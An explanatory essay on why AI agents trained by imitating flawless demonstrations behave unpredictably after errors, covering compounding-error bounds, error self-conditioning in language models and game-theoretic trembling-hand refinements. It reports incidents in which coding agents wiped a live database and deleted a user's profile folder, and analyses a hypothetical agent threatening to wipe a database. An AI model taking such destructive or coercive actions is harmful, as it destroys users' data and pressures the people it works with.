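# Specifying AI behavior in states that correct demonstrations never visit

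## Demonstrations, policies and the states they leave out

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it recordings of an expert at work. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Few people could write down a formula for good driving, but many can drive while a computer records their steering and braking. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that showing can also be safer than letting a robot learn by trial and error, since the robot may make some of its errors near people. The method has since spread to software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes it as common practice to train such an agent to copy the runs of a stronger model.

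Recordings of an expert who never makes a mistake don't show how to correct one. Nor do they show how to handle faults or interference that didn't occur during the recording. A machine trained on these recordings will meet some of these situations once it is at work. Its behavior there depends on something other than the recordings, and its builders may not know what. Proposals for closing this gap come from robotics, game theory and the companies that write rules of conduct for their language models.

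### The basic terms, and a database that can break

Suppose a company gives a software agent the job of moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The move takes 20 steps.

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the number of the current step and whether the tables are intact. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *run* is one pass through the job from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in a run, which is 20 here. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent has never met. A *demonstration* is a recorded run in which an expert acts correctly throughout.

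*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy out of demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues break it into four steps. The engineers collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (usually a neural network with adjustable parameters), choose a loss, meaning a number that measures how far the policy's actions lie from the expert's, and then adjust the parameters until the loss is small. It is the same procedure that teaches a computer to label photographs, with states in place of the photographs and the expert's actions in place of the labels. For a policy that gives probabilities, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a loss that in simplified notation reads

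L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)], averaged over the pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations,

where π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the expert did.

The experts who recorded the database migration never slipped. The trained agent does: at each step it has a 1% chance of issuing a wrong command, which damages a table. Call the damaged condition M. The agent notices the damage at once, before the step is over, and has three options. It can press on to the end of the run with a broken table, restore a backup and go on to the next step, or stop and report to a human. A run without a slip loses nothing. The losses after a slip are these:

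| Action in M | Loss after a slip | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Press on | 1 for each step left, counting the current one | 1.97 |
| Restore a backup | 1, once | 0.20 |
| Stop and report | 3, and the run ends | 0.55 |

The chance of completing all 20 steps without a slip is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of the agent's runs reach M, which none of the demonstrations reach.

The last column is calculated from the same numbers. A first slip at step t has probability 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01, and pressing on then leads to a loss of 21 − t (16 for a slip at step 5). Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results over the 20 steps gives 1.97; further slips in a table that is already broken add no loss. Restoring incurs a loss of 1 at each slip, and an agent that always restores slips 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 times per run on average. Stopping incurs a loss of 3 in 18.2% of runs.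 Restoring is therefore the right choice at every step except the last, where pressing on leads to the same loss. Nobody could learn this from the demonstrations, because they contain neither the state nor the losses.

### Why more correct demonstrations do not help

A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state turns up over many runs. The demonstrators spend one twentieth of their time in each of the 20 intact states and none in the damaged ones. An *off-path state* is one, like M, that has probability zero when everyone follows the demonstrated policy. The trained agent has a different distribution, which depends on its own choices. A table is broken during one step in a hundred if the agent always restores, and during about one in ten if it always presses on.

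*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains why this shift makes a good training score weak evidence that a car in a driving simulator will drive well. Training reduces error in the states the expert visited, but when the trained policy acts, each small error changes the state it reaches next, and the errors can compound.

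Suppose two policies agree in every state the demonstrators visit and differ everywhere else. If both start in the same visited state, with no slips or interference, they take the same action, so the next state has the same distribution under both. They agree again in that state, and so on to the end of the run. Every possible run therefore has the same probability under both policies, and no number of recordings can distinguish them. Changing the policy in an off-path state also leaves the loss unchanged, because that state contributes no term to the average.

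A very large number of policies can pass this test. The migration has 20 damaged states, one for each step, and three options in each, so 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion, fit the demonstrations equally well. They include "always restore" and "always press on", although one of these loses ten times as much as the other.

States that correct demonstrations never visit pose a different problem from an ordinary shortage of data. Demonstrations can also miss states that the expert rarely visits, but recording more demonstrations fixes that. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that when the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the average gap between the performance of behavior cloning and that of the expert shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. They observe that the learner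 can only act arbitrarily in a state missing from the data, but that with enough data it rarely reaches one. The guarantee applies to an agent that copies the expert exactly wherever it has seen the expert act, in an unchanged environment. It does not cover an agent that keeps making a mistake once in a hundred steps, however many demonstrations it has trained on.

Neural networks generalize, carrying over to a new state what worked in similar ones. Behavior cloning depends on this. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists among the method's assumptions that one can infer the correct action for any state from the demonstrations. That may be reasonable for a road that looks much like the recorded ones, though Gammelli and colleagues warn that a car which has learned to turn right at a particular intersection can fail at intersections the expert never visited.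 The assumption looks weaker for M, because a database with one broken table at step 12 closely resembles an intact database at step 12, where the demonstrated action is to carry on. Generalizing from the nearest example would then lead to carrying on, the worst choice in the table. A language model might restore the backup instead because it has read a good deal of advice to database administrators, but that choice would come from the advice rather than the demonstrations.

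Experiments with language models fit this picture, with some reservations. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, report that when models train only on flawless reasoning about a limited set of problems, adding more correct solutions stops bringing steady improvement, and that a model often struggles to recover once it has made an error. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tested recovery directly by making trained agents resume from 100 histories per benchmark that already contained mistakes. The benchmarks covered question answering with tools, household chores in a text world and online shopping. Agents trained on a stronger teacher model's runs did better than agents trained on their own runs when both started the task afresh, but the two groups succeeded about equally often when they started from the faulty histories.

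It is harder to say how much those states matter. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Part of that gap is probably due to task difficulty, since errors are easier to fix in easy tasks, which are also easier to finish. The result for partial recovery is more informative. Agents that fixed only some of their errors finished 18.0% of the time, no better than agents that fixed none. One broken table may be enough to make a migration fail, even if the agent has repaired the others well.

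### How an agent leaves the path

The agent's own error is the most obvious route into states that the demonstrations leave out, and better training makes it rarer. A case from July 2026 comes close to the example. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists a developer's report that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model reset a live database while repairing its structure. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent gave a migration tool the address of the live database where the tool expected a scratch copy. The tool wipes scratch copies before using them, so it deleted all 22 tables. The agent then stopped, told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame, which is the "stop and report" option. Backups and other sources supplied much of the lost data.

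An attempted repair can also cause damage. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) relayed another user's story, in which the agent concluded that it had put a backup in the wrong folder and deleted the folder to clean up. The folder held the user's whole profile. Each story rests on one user's online post, and neither shows what the model's training data contained, so they illustrate the problem without proving that missing demonstrations caused it.

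Outside disturbances can also lead to off-path states, as when a disk fills up or a connection drops halfway through a copy. The agent's policy doesn't affect how often connections drop, but it determines how the agent responds. Such a state is off-path in the strict sense only if the recording conditions ruled it out, as they would if the experts worked on a clean test server with nobody else connected. If connections sometimes dropped during recording, the experts dealt with it, and a large enough set of demonstrations will include a few examples.

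Other agents can also cause these states, as when a colleague deletes a table during the migration or an attacker corrupts one on purpose. How often they do so can depend on the policy itself, because they respond to incentives and a failing disk does not. If everyone knows that the agent shuts down whenever it finds a damaged table, someone who wants to block the migration has a reason to damage one.

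These cases may look identical to the agent. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. They write that the missed grasp "records an outcome, not its cause", which might be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip or a movement that came too late. The right remedy still depends on the cause. Restoring a backup fixes an accidental deletion, but a colleague who deleted the table deliberately will probably delete it again.

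### Moves that nobody makes

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has its own version of the problem. A *game tree* represents a game as branching points. One player moves at each point, each branch is a possible action, and each endpoint gives the players' payoffs. An *information set* groups the points that the player about to move cannot tell apart, such as "I slipped and broke this table" and "someone else broke it". A player's *strategy* specifies an action for every information set, including those that play never reaches, so it is a policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The *equilibrium path* consists of the points that play can reach when everyone follows those strategies.

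The definition permits almost any plan for points off that path, even a foolish one, because changing a plan for a point that play never reaches leaves the player's payoff the same. Such a plan can still affect what other players do. Suppose the migration agent's policy is to wipe the entire database if a colleague locks a table. The colleague would like to lock one, but leaves the tables alone to avoid losing the database. Neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though carrying out the threat would be a disaster for the agent too. Someone who recorded these migrations for years would see 20 orderly steps each time and have no way of knowing about the threat. Game theorists have proposed extra conditions, called *equilibrium refinements*, to reject equilibria like this one. Some of them assume that every player occasionally makes a move by accident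 (a *tremble*), so that every point in the tree has at least a small chance of being reached.

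## How small errors carry a learned policy away from demonstrated states

The migration agent issues a wrong command once in a hundred steps. The resulting harm depends on the length of the run and on what the agent does after each error.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the run's length. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. Suppose that a step can lose at most 1. Then the policy's expected loss over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. When the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the argument goes as follows:

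1. The policy and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so up to that moment the policy meets only states that the expert also meets.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at step t of the expert's runs.
3. From step t onwards the policy loses at most 1 per step, or H − t + 1 in total.
4. Multiplying and adding over the steps gives an extra loss of at most Σ ε_t (H − t + 1). The bracket never exceeds H, and the ε_t add up to Hε, so the total is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

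H appears twice because a longer run gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for a mistake to disrupt.

In the migration, ε is 0.01 and H is 20. If the agent presses on after a slip, the sum in the last step of the argument is 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.10. The exact figure is lower, 1.97, because the agent can make its first slip at a given step only if it hasn't slipped before. The bound is 400 × 0.01 = 4, about twice the true loss. An agent could reach the bound if it had a 20% chance of slipping at step 1 and no chance afterwards. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but pressing on would lose 0.2 × 20 = 4.

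Longer migrations with the same slip rate show the difference between the two responses:

| Steps in the run | Bound H²ε | Average loss, pressing on | Average loss, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 16 | 7.23 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.24 | 1.00 |

Doubling the run from 20 steps to 40 doubles the loss for an agent that recovers from its errors and multiplies it by 3.7 for an agent that continues without recovering.

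In some tasks, one mistake can cause many more. In the lecture notes *Imitation Learning*, Vodrahalli (2017) describes a learner that presses one of two buttons in each round. The right button depends on a picture and on the learner's previous answer, so one wrong press makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. The expert never pressed the wrong button, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for a prediction task of this kind. With 20 rounds and an error rate of 1%, it gives 1.86 expected mistakes, compared with 0.20 if each mistake affected only its own round.

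These examples show that a policy with a small error rate can lose a great deal, but not that a learner has to end up with such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single run. They then constructed harder problems, on which every learning method loses at least on the order of SH²/N, where S is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can question the expert during its N runs. Part of the difficulty is that the learner doesn't know where each action leads in a state it has never visited. Rajaraman and colleagues found a method whose loss grows only as H^1.5 for a learner that already knows how the environment responds to every action.

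### Recoverability

Restoring a backup keeps the loss low because one slip then spoils only one step. Ross and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let Q(s, a) be the expected loss from taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. The *recoverability* of a task, u, is the largest value of

Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action)

over the states that the policy can reach and the actions available there. In words, it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that a policy loses at most uHε′ more than the expert, where ε′ is its error rate on the states that it reaches itself.

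The proof uses a run in which the policy acts for the first few steps and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. This matters only if the two would choose differently, and then it lowers performance by at most u. After H such moves, the policy acts throughout, and the total drop in performance is at most uHε′.

Suppose the migration expert would restore a backup after any slip, except at the last step, where continuing leads to the same loss. A slip then adds 1 to the loss, as does each step of delay in repairing it, so u is 1. (Stopping would raise u to 2, but neither agent here stops.) The agent that restores differs from the expert 0.20 times per run and loses 0.20. The agent that continues differs from the expert when it slips and at each step where the expert would have restored, for a total of 1.97 times per run and a loss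 of 1.97. Both agents have an error rate of 1% on the demonstrations, but the second agent's rate is about 10% on the states it reaches itself.

Recoverability depends on the task and the expert, and u can be as large as H. If the company kept no backups and had nobody on call, a slip at step 1 would lead to a loss of 20 no matter who was in charge, and the bound would return to 4. Making a backup therefore lowers the potential damage without changing the policy. Ross and colleagues observe that u stays constant as runs get longer if the expert can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been. The same holds if the effect of a mistake shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, since the losses then form a geometric series with a finite sum.

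Being able to recover from errors in a task helps only if the policy has learned how to do it. The uHε′ bound is only useful if the policy agrees with the expert in states such as M, and ordinary demonstrations give no evidence of whether it does. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, the expert provides this evidence by showing what to do in the states that the learner reaches.

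### Making departures rarer with log loss

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain behavior cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the dependence on H disappears if training replaces the count of mistakes with the log loss, −log π(a | s), which language models are already trained to minimize.

Their proof bounds the extra loss over whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run, and let R be the most that a run can lose. Runs without a disagreement lose nothing relative to the expert, so the extra loss is at most Rp. In the migration, p is 18.2% and R is 20, so the extra loss is at most about 3.6.

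Two further facts let the demonstrations control p. The policy's runs and the expert's runs coincide until the first disagreement, so p is the same whichever set of runs one measures it on, and covariate shift adds nothing. Also, adding up the log loss over a run gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to all the expert's actions in that run. Minimizing it therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Its standard guarantees limit how far the policy's distribution over runs can lie from the expert's. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

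extra loss ≤ 8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. H no longer appears.

With a million candidate policies, about 13,500 demonstrations are enough for the same argument to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of runs contain a disagreement. The number of demonstrations is the same whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000.

The bound needs several assumptions:

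- The expert must be one of the candidate policies.
- The expert must always take the same action in the same state. If it sometimes varies, the guarantee shrinks in general only as 1/√N.
- The number of candidates must not grow with H. This is reasonable when one neural network handles every step. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with H, which is how Rajaraman and colleagues could prove that the square is unavoidable in their setting.
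- R must stay fixed. If every step can lose 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Foster and colleagues also cloned experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, varying the length of the runs. After rescaling the rewards, they found that longer runs did not widen the gap to the expert.

These results concern how often the policy leaves the demonstrated path. The factor R accounts for the worst outcome that could follow, and training does nothing to improve on that outcome. If log loss cut the migration agent's slips by a factor of ten, the agent would reach M about a tenth as often, but its choice there would be as arbitrary as before.

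The migration agent also violates the first assumption. The best policy available to it still slips on 1% of steps, so a 200-step run would contain a slip 87% of the time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies learners whose candidate policies do not include the expert. It proves that under next-token prediction, the usual log-loss training of language models, the factor by which the learner's error exceeds the best candidate's can grow with H. A more robust version holds this factor to roughly H, and any objective of the same type must let it grow at least that fast. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle, given enough computation.

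### Continuous actions

The bounds so far count any mismatch with the expert as an error, which makes sense when the learner chooses among commands or words. But a learner that predicts steering angles to within a hundredth of a degree may still never match the expert exactly, in which case its error rate is 100% and the bounds are useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner can estimate a smooth rule from N examples to within about 1/N and still have probability 1 of not matching it exactly.

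Perhaps near misses don't matter, at least in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can matter enormously. They constructed problems that are stable both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The learner's policy is "simple" in their sense if its average action varies smoothly with the current state and any randomness is the same in every state. A learner can then achieve a small error on the expert's states, yet for every method that returns a simple policy there is some problem in the family where its error in use is at least a constant times

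1.05^H × (the achievable error on the expert's states),

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may bend. The first factor is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart, as in this example with two cars. Let x be a car's distance from the center of its lane, and suppose x halves at each step if nobody steers. Steering by v adds v to x in car A and subtracts v from x in car B. The expert in car A steers by −0.6x, which turns x into 0.5x − 0.6x = −0.1x, and the expert in car B steers by +0.6x with the same result. If both experts always drove exactly in the center of the lane, x was zero throughout and the recordings would look the same. But a learner that uses car B's rule in car A turns x into 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so an error of one centimeter grows to almost seven in 20 steps and to more than a meter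 in 50.

In this toy version, the learner could choose not to steer, which is safe in both cars. Simchowitz and colleagues rule that out by using higher-dimensional systems, in which doing nothing would copy the expert poorly on the demonstrated states. A simple policy that copies the expert well on those states makes one of the two systems unstable, and the learner cannot know whether it is in that system. A learner that knew its system could restrict itself to policies that keep it stable.

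The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, whether it clones the expert's behavior or infers what the expert was trying to achieve, as long as it has no further contact with the environment. More complicated policies can be exceptions, such as those that react abruptly to small changes, remember earlier states or vary their randomness from state to state. But when the system itself may be unstable, like a pole balanced on end, exponential growth of the error is unavoidable in the worst case for any policy learned from recordings alone.

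The most direct remedy for off-path states is to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behavior cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded runs are sufficiently spread out around the ideal path. In the car example, this spread helps because an expert who sometimes drifts a little to one side shows how to steer back and which way the wheel turns the car. Adding noise during recording is one way to get such data.

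They also simulated one of their hard stable systems. A standard neural network trained to minimize squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time (*action chunking*) improved it further. But random actions, or none at all, produced smaller errors than any trained policy, because the system settled without control.

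It is unclear how common such systems are in practice. Foster and colleagues' walking task also has continuous actions, but their cloned policies did not get worse on longer runs. The exponential bound shows that some harmless-looking tasks are very hard to learn from perfect recordings, but an engineer can't tell from it whether a particular robot arm's task is one of them.

### When errors stay in the context

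Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so the log-loss results come closer to describing them. But a model's *context*, the text it reads before producing its next output, includes its own earlier answers in a long task. A mistake therefore still changes the model's input after someone has repaired the damage outside the context.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

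The decline might have occurred because long texts are harder to process than short ones. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then tested accuracy at turn 100. To avoid counting old mistakes again, they marked an answer correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models coped better with length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

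Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy considerably, and smaller windows helped more. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but many tasks depend on much earlier events. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context and introduced new mistakes.

Self-conditioning complicates the migration example. Restoring a backup returns the database to an intact state but leaves the wrong command in the agent's context, so the agent isn't back in a state that the demonstrations cover. If its slip rate rose from 1% to 5% after the first slip, the average loss from always restoring would rise from 0.20 to 0.27, which is still far better than pressing on. But the 5% is made up, and no theory gives the real number. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547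 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over many steps.

Evidence from real agent tasks is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping), and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). They caution that the correctness of a single step in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

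*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a more controlled case. Serval had the model Qwen3-8B keep a ledger and number each entry, then secretly added 10 to one of the entry numbers in its history. In all 20 runs, the model could still count, but it continued from the false number as if its own last answer were correct. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

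Both results concern models that answer immediately. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps first. Sinha and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Later work shows that reasoning doesn't always solve this problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check the attempts before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points across eight kinds of task. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. The strongest models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken,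 lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, and from 87.5% to 81.7% on a set from 2025.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24 and the structures of different solutions can be compared. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced solutions that resembled it more closely than their unprompted solutions did. The running-total results may differ because a new word to look up gives a model little reason to revisit its old answers, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem is hard to ignore. An agent repairing its own migration also faces its own failed attempt, since it must read the record of what it did in order to undo it.

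An error planted in a model's reasoning does not always lead to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in the remaining 28%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to check their own solutions also became better at catching errors planted partway through their reasoning.

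## Trembling-hand perfection and policies that allow for mistakes

Game theorists use trembles, which are small probabilities assigned to every possible mistake, to reject bad plans for points that normal play never reaches. They keep only the plans that still make sense as those probabilities shrink to zero.

### Empty threats

Suppose again that the migration agent plans to wipe the database if a colleague locks a table. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) discusses a game whose payoffs fit this story. If the colleague leaves the tables alone, the colleague gets 1 and the agent gets 3. If the colleague locks a table, the agent can wipe the database, which gives both of them 0, or work around the lock, which gives the colleague 3 and the agent 1. The threat is part of a Nash equilibrium because the colleague would drop from 1 to 0 by locking a table, and as long as the colleague doesn't,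 the agent gets 3 whatever it plans to do about a lock.

Poker programs have the same weakness, even though no threats are involved. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, explain that a Nash strategy guarantees a player only the overall value of the game. After an opponent's large mistake, a player following the strategy may play badly enough to lose everything gained from it. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, was based on Nash equilibrium.

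In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition. A *subgame* is the part of a game tree that starts at a single point, as long as no information set contains points both inside and outside it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. When players can see all earlier moves, working backward from the endpoints finds such an equilibrium. After a lock, the agent gets 1 by working around it and 0 by wiping the database, so the plan to wipe the database cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The colleague expects the agent to work around a lock, and so locks the table to get 3 instead of 1.

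### What subgame perfection misses

The test has no effect where a player cannot tell which point the game has reached. Suppose the colleague can leave a table alone, improve it or damage it. The agent learns that the table has changed but not how, and must either keep the change or undo it. The payoffs come from another of van Damme's examples, with the colleague's listed first:

| Colleague's action | Agent keeps the change | Agent undoes the change |
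|---|---|---|
| Leave the table alone | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Improve the table | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Damage the table | 0, 1 | 0, x |

The number x is the agent's payoff from undoing real damage. Suppose first that the only backup is too old to help, so x is 0. Keeping the change then gives the agent 1 and undoing it gives 0, whatever the colleague did. Yet "leave the table alone" and "undo any change" form a Nash equilibrium, because the colleague would get at most 1 by touching the table. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect. The agent's information set contains two points, so no subgame begins at the agent's move and there is nothing further to check.

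This gap led Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, to a new definition. His construction has four steps:

1. Give every action at every information set a minimum probability above zero. The minimums can differ between actions.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this *perturbed game*, in which no player may go below the minimums.
3. Lower the minimums toward zero, finding an equilibrium each time.
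4. Keep any set of strategies that these equilibria approach.

The result is a *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*. Play now reaches every part of the tree, so a bad plan anywhere lowers the expected payoff of the player who holds it. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

In the example, suppose the colleague means to leave the table alone but improves it by accident 1% of the time and damages it 1% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.98 if it keeps changes and 1.96 if it undoes them. Keeping them also gives the higher payoff at every smaller accident rate. Once the agent keeps changes, the colleague does better by improving the table, for a payoff close to 3, so "improve" and "keep" are the only strategies that satisfy trembling-hand perfection.

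### How likely each mistake should be

If the backup is recent, x might be 4. If accidental changes are equally likely to improve or damage the table, undoing a change now gives the agent 2 on average, and keeping it gives 1. The agent should therefore undo changes, the colleague should leave the table alone, and this equilibrium becomes trembling-hand perfect. Selten's definition requires only that the strategies remain best responses along some sequence of shrinking mistakes, and here any such sequence works if more than a quarter of the accidental changes do damage.

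But the colleague would never damage the table on purpose, because damaging it gives 0 and leaving it alone gives 2. The equilibrium still depends on damage being possible. If damage were impossible, the agent would know that any change was an improvement and would keep it, and the equilibrium would fail.

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, responded by making serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. Under his condition, whenever one strategy gives a player less than another, the player may use the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one, where ε is a small number. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of strategies that meet this condition as ε goes to zero. Improving the table always gives the colleague more than damaging it. With ε at 0.01, there is at most one case of damage for every 100 improvements, so undoing 101 changes gives the agent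 at most 4 in total, while keeping them gives 101. The agent therefore keeps changes, and "improve" and "keep" are again the only strategies left.

It is less clear why worse mistakes should be rarer. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrikx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson's thought experiment doesn't justify the idea, and they derive it from the players' strategic choices instead. People may take more care when more is at stake, but a migration tool accepts the address of a live database just as it accepts that of a scratch copy. A software agent will make serious mistakes less often only if something, such as its training or a request for confirmation, makes them less likely.

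In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) puts a minimum probability only on the behavior that the player has observed, and assumes that the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible. A player who sees one surprising move has learned that the opponent sometimes makes it, but has no reason to think that the opponent makes every other mistake too. In the example, the agent has seen a change, so the combined probability of improvement and damage must be positive. Improving the table is the better of the two for the colleague, so the agent should assume that the change is an improvement and keep it.

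### Allowing for one's own future mistakes

Selten's players guard against their own later mistakes as well as other players', which can lead to odd choices. In a third game from van Damme's chapter, a player can do a job or hand it to a partner. The player gets 1 if the job is done correctly and 0 otherwise. Selten's definition allows the player to hand the job over, on the assumption that the player is more likely to make a mistake than the partner, even though a player who plans to do the job correctly, and does, is certain to get 1.

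Van Damme introduced *quasi-perfect equilibrium* in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984) to remove such choices. Each player allows for others' future mistakes but expects to make none, even after making mistakes earlier. In this game, the player does the job alone. Van Damme also proved that every proper equilibrium leads to a quasi-perfect one in any game tree with the same strategies and payoffs.

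Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, use a one-player game to show a drawback of quasi-perfect equilibrium. The player can take a payoff of 1 now, or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Taking the 1 now and planning to take it later are both quasi-perfect, because a player who assumes they won't slip later expects 1 either way. With a 1% chance of slipping at the second choice, waiting is worth only 0.99, and Blume and Meier ask why anyone would run the risk. In their alternative, players take their own future slips into account, but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' slips. The player then takes the sure payoff, and this change doesn't bring back the unnecessary handover.

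Whether to assume that a machine makes mistakes depends on the machine. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) study games between a machine that never errs and an opponent who might. This suits a poker program, which can carry out its chosen move exactly. In their experiments, which included a late stage of a hand from Libratus's match, the resulting strategies tended to do better than Nash strategies against imperfect opponents. The migration agent does make mistakes, so it shouldn't make plans that depend on carrying them out perfectly.

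### One agent and its own slips

The original migration task has only one player, which makes Selten's construction an ordinary optimization. One gives the agent a slip rate, finds the policy with the lowest expected loss, and repeats the calculation with smaller rates. These are the average losses per run for an agent that always responds to damage in the same way:

| Slip rate per step | Press on | Restore a backup | Stop and report |
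|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.209 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| 0.01% | 0.0210 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no slips, the three responses tie. Restoring has the lowest loss at every small positive slip rate, so it remains the best choice as the rate approaches zero. It is also the best choice at each step considered separately, as long as more than one step is left. Leaving the table broken for another step adds a loss of 1. Stopping adds a loss of 3, while restoring adds 1 plus the expected loss from later slips, which is at most 19 times the slip rate. Restoring is therefore better than stopping at any slip rate below about 10%. The construction does not break the tie between restoring and pressing on at the last step.

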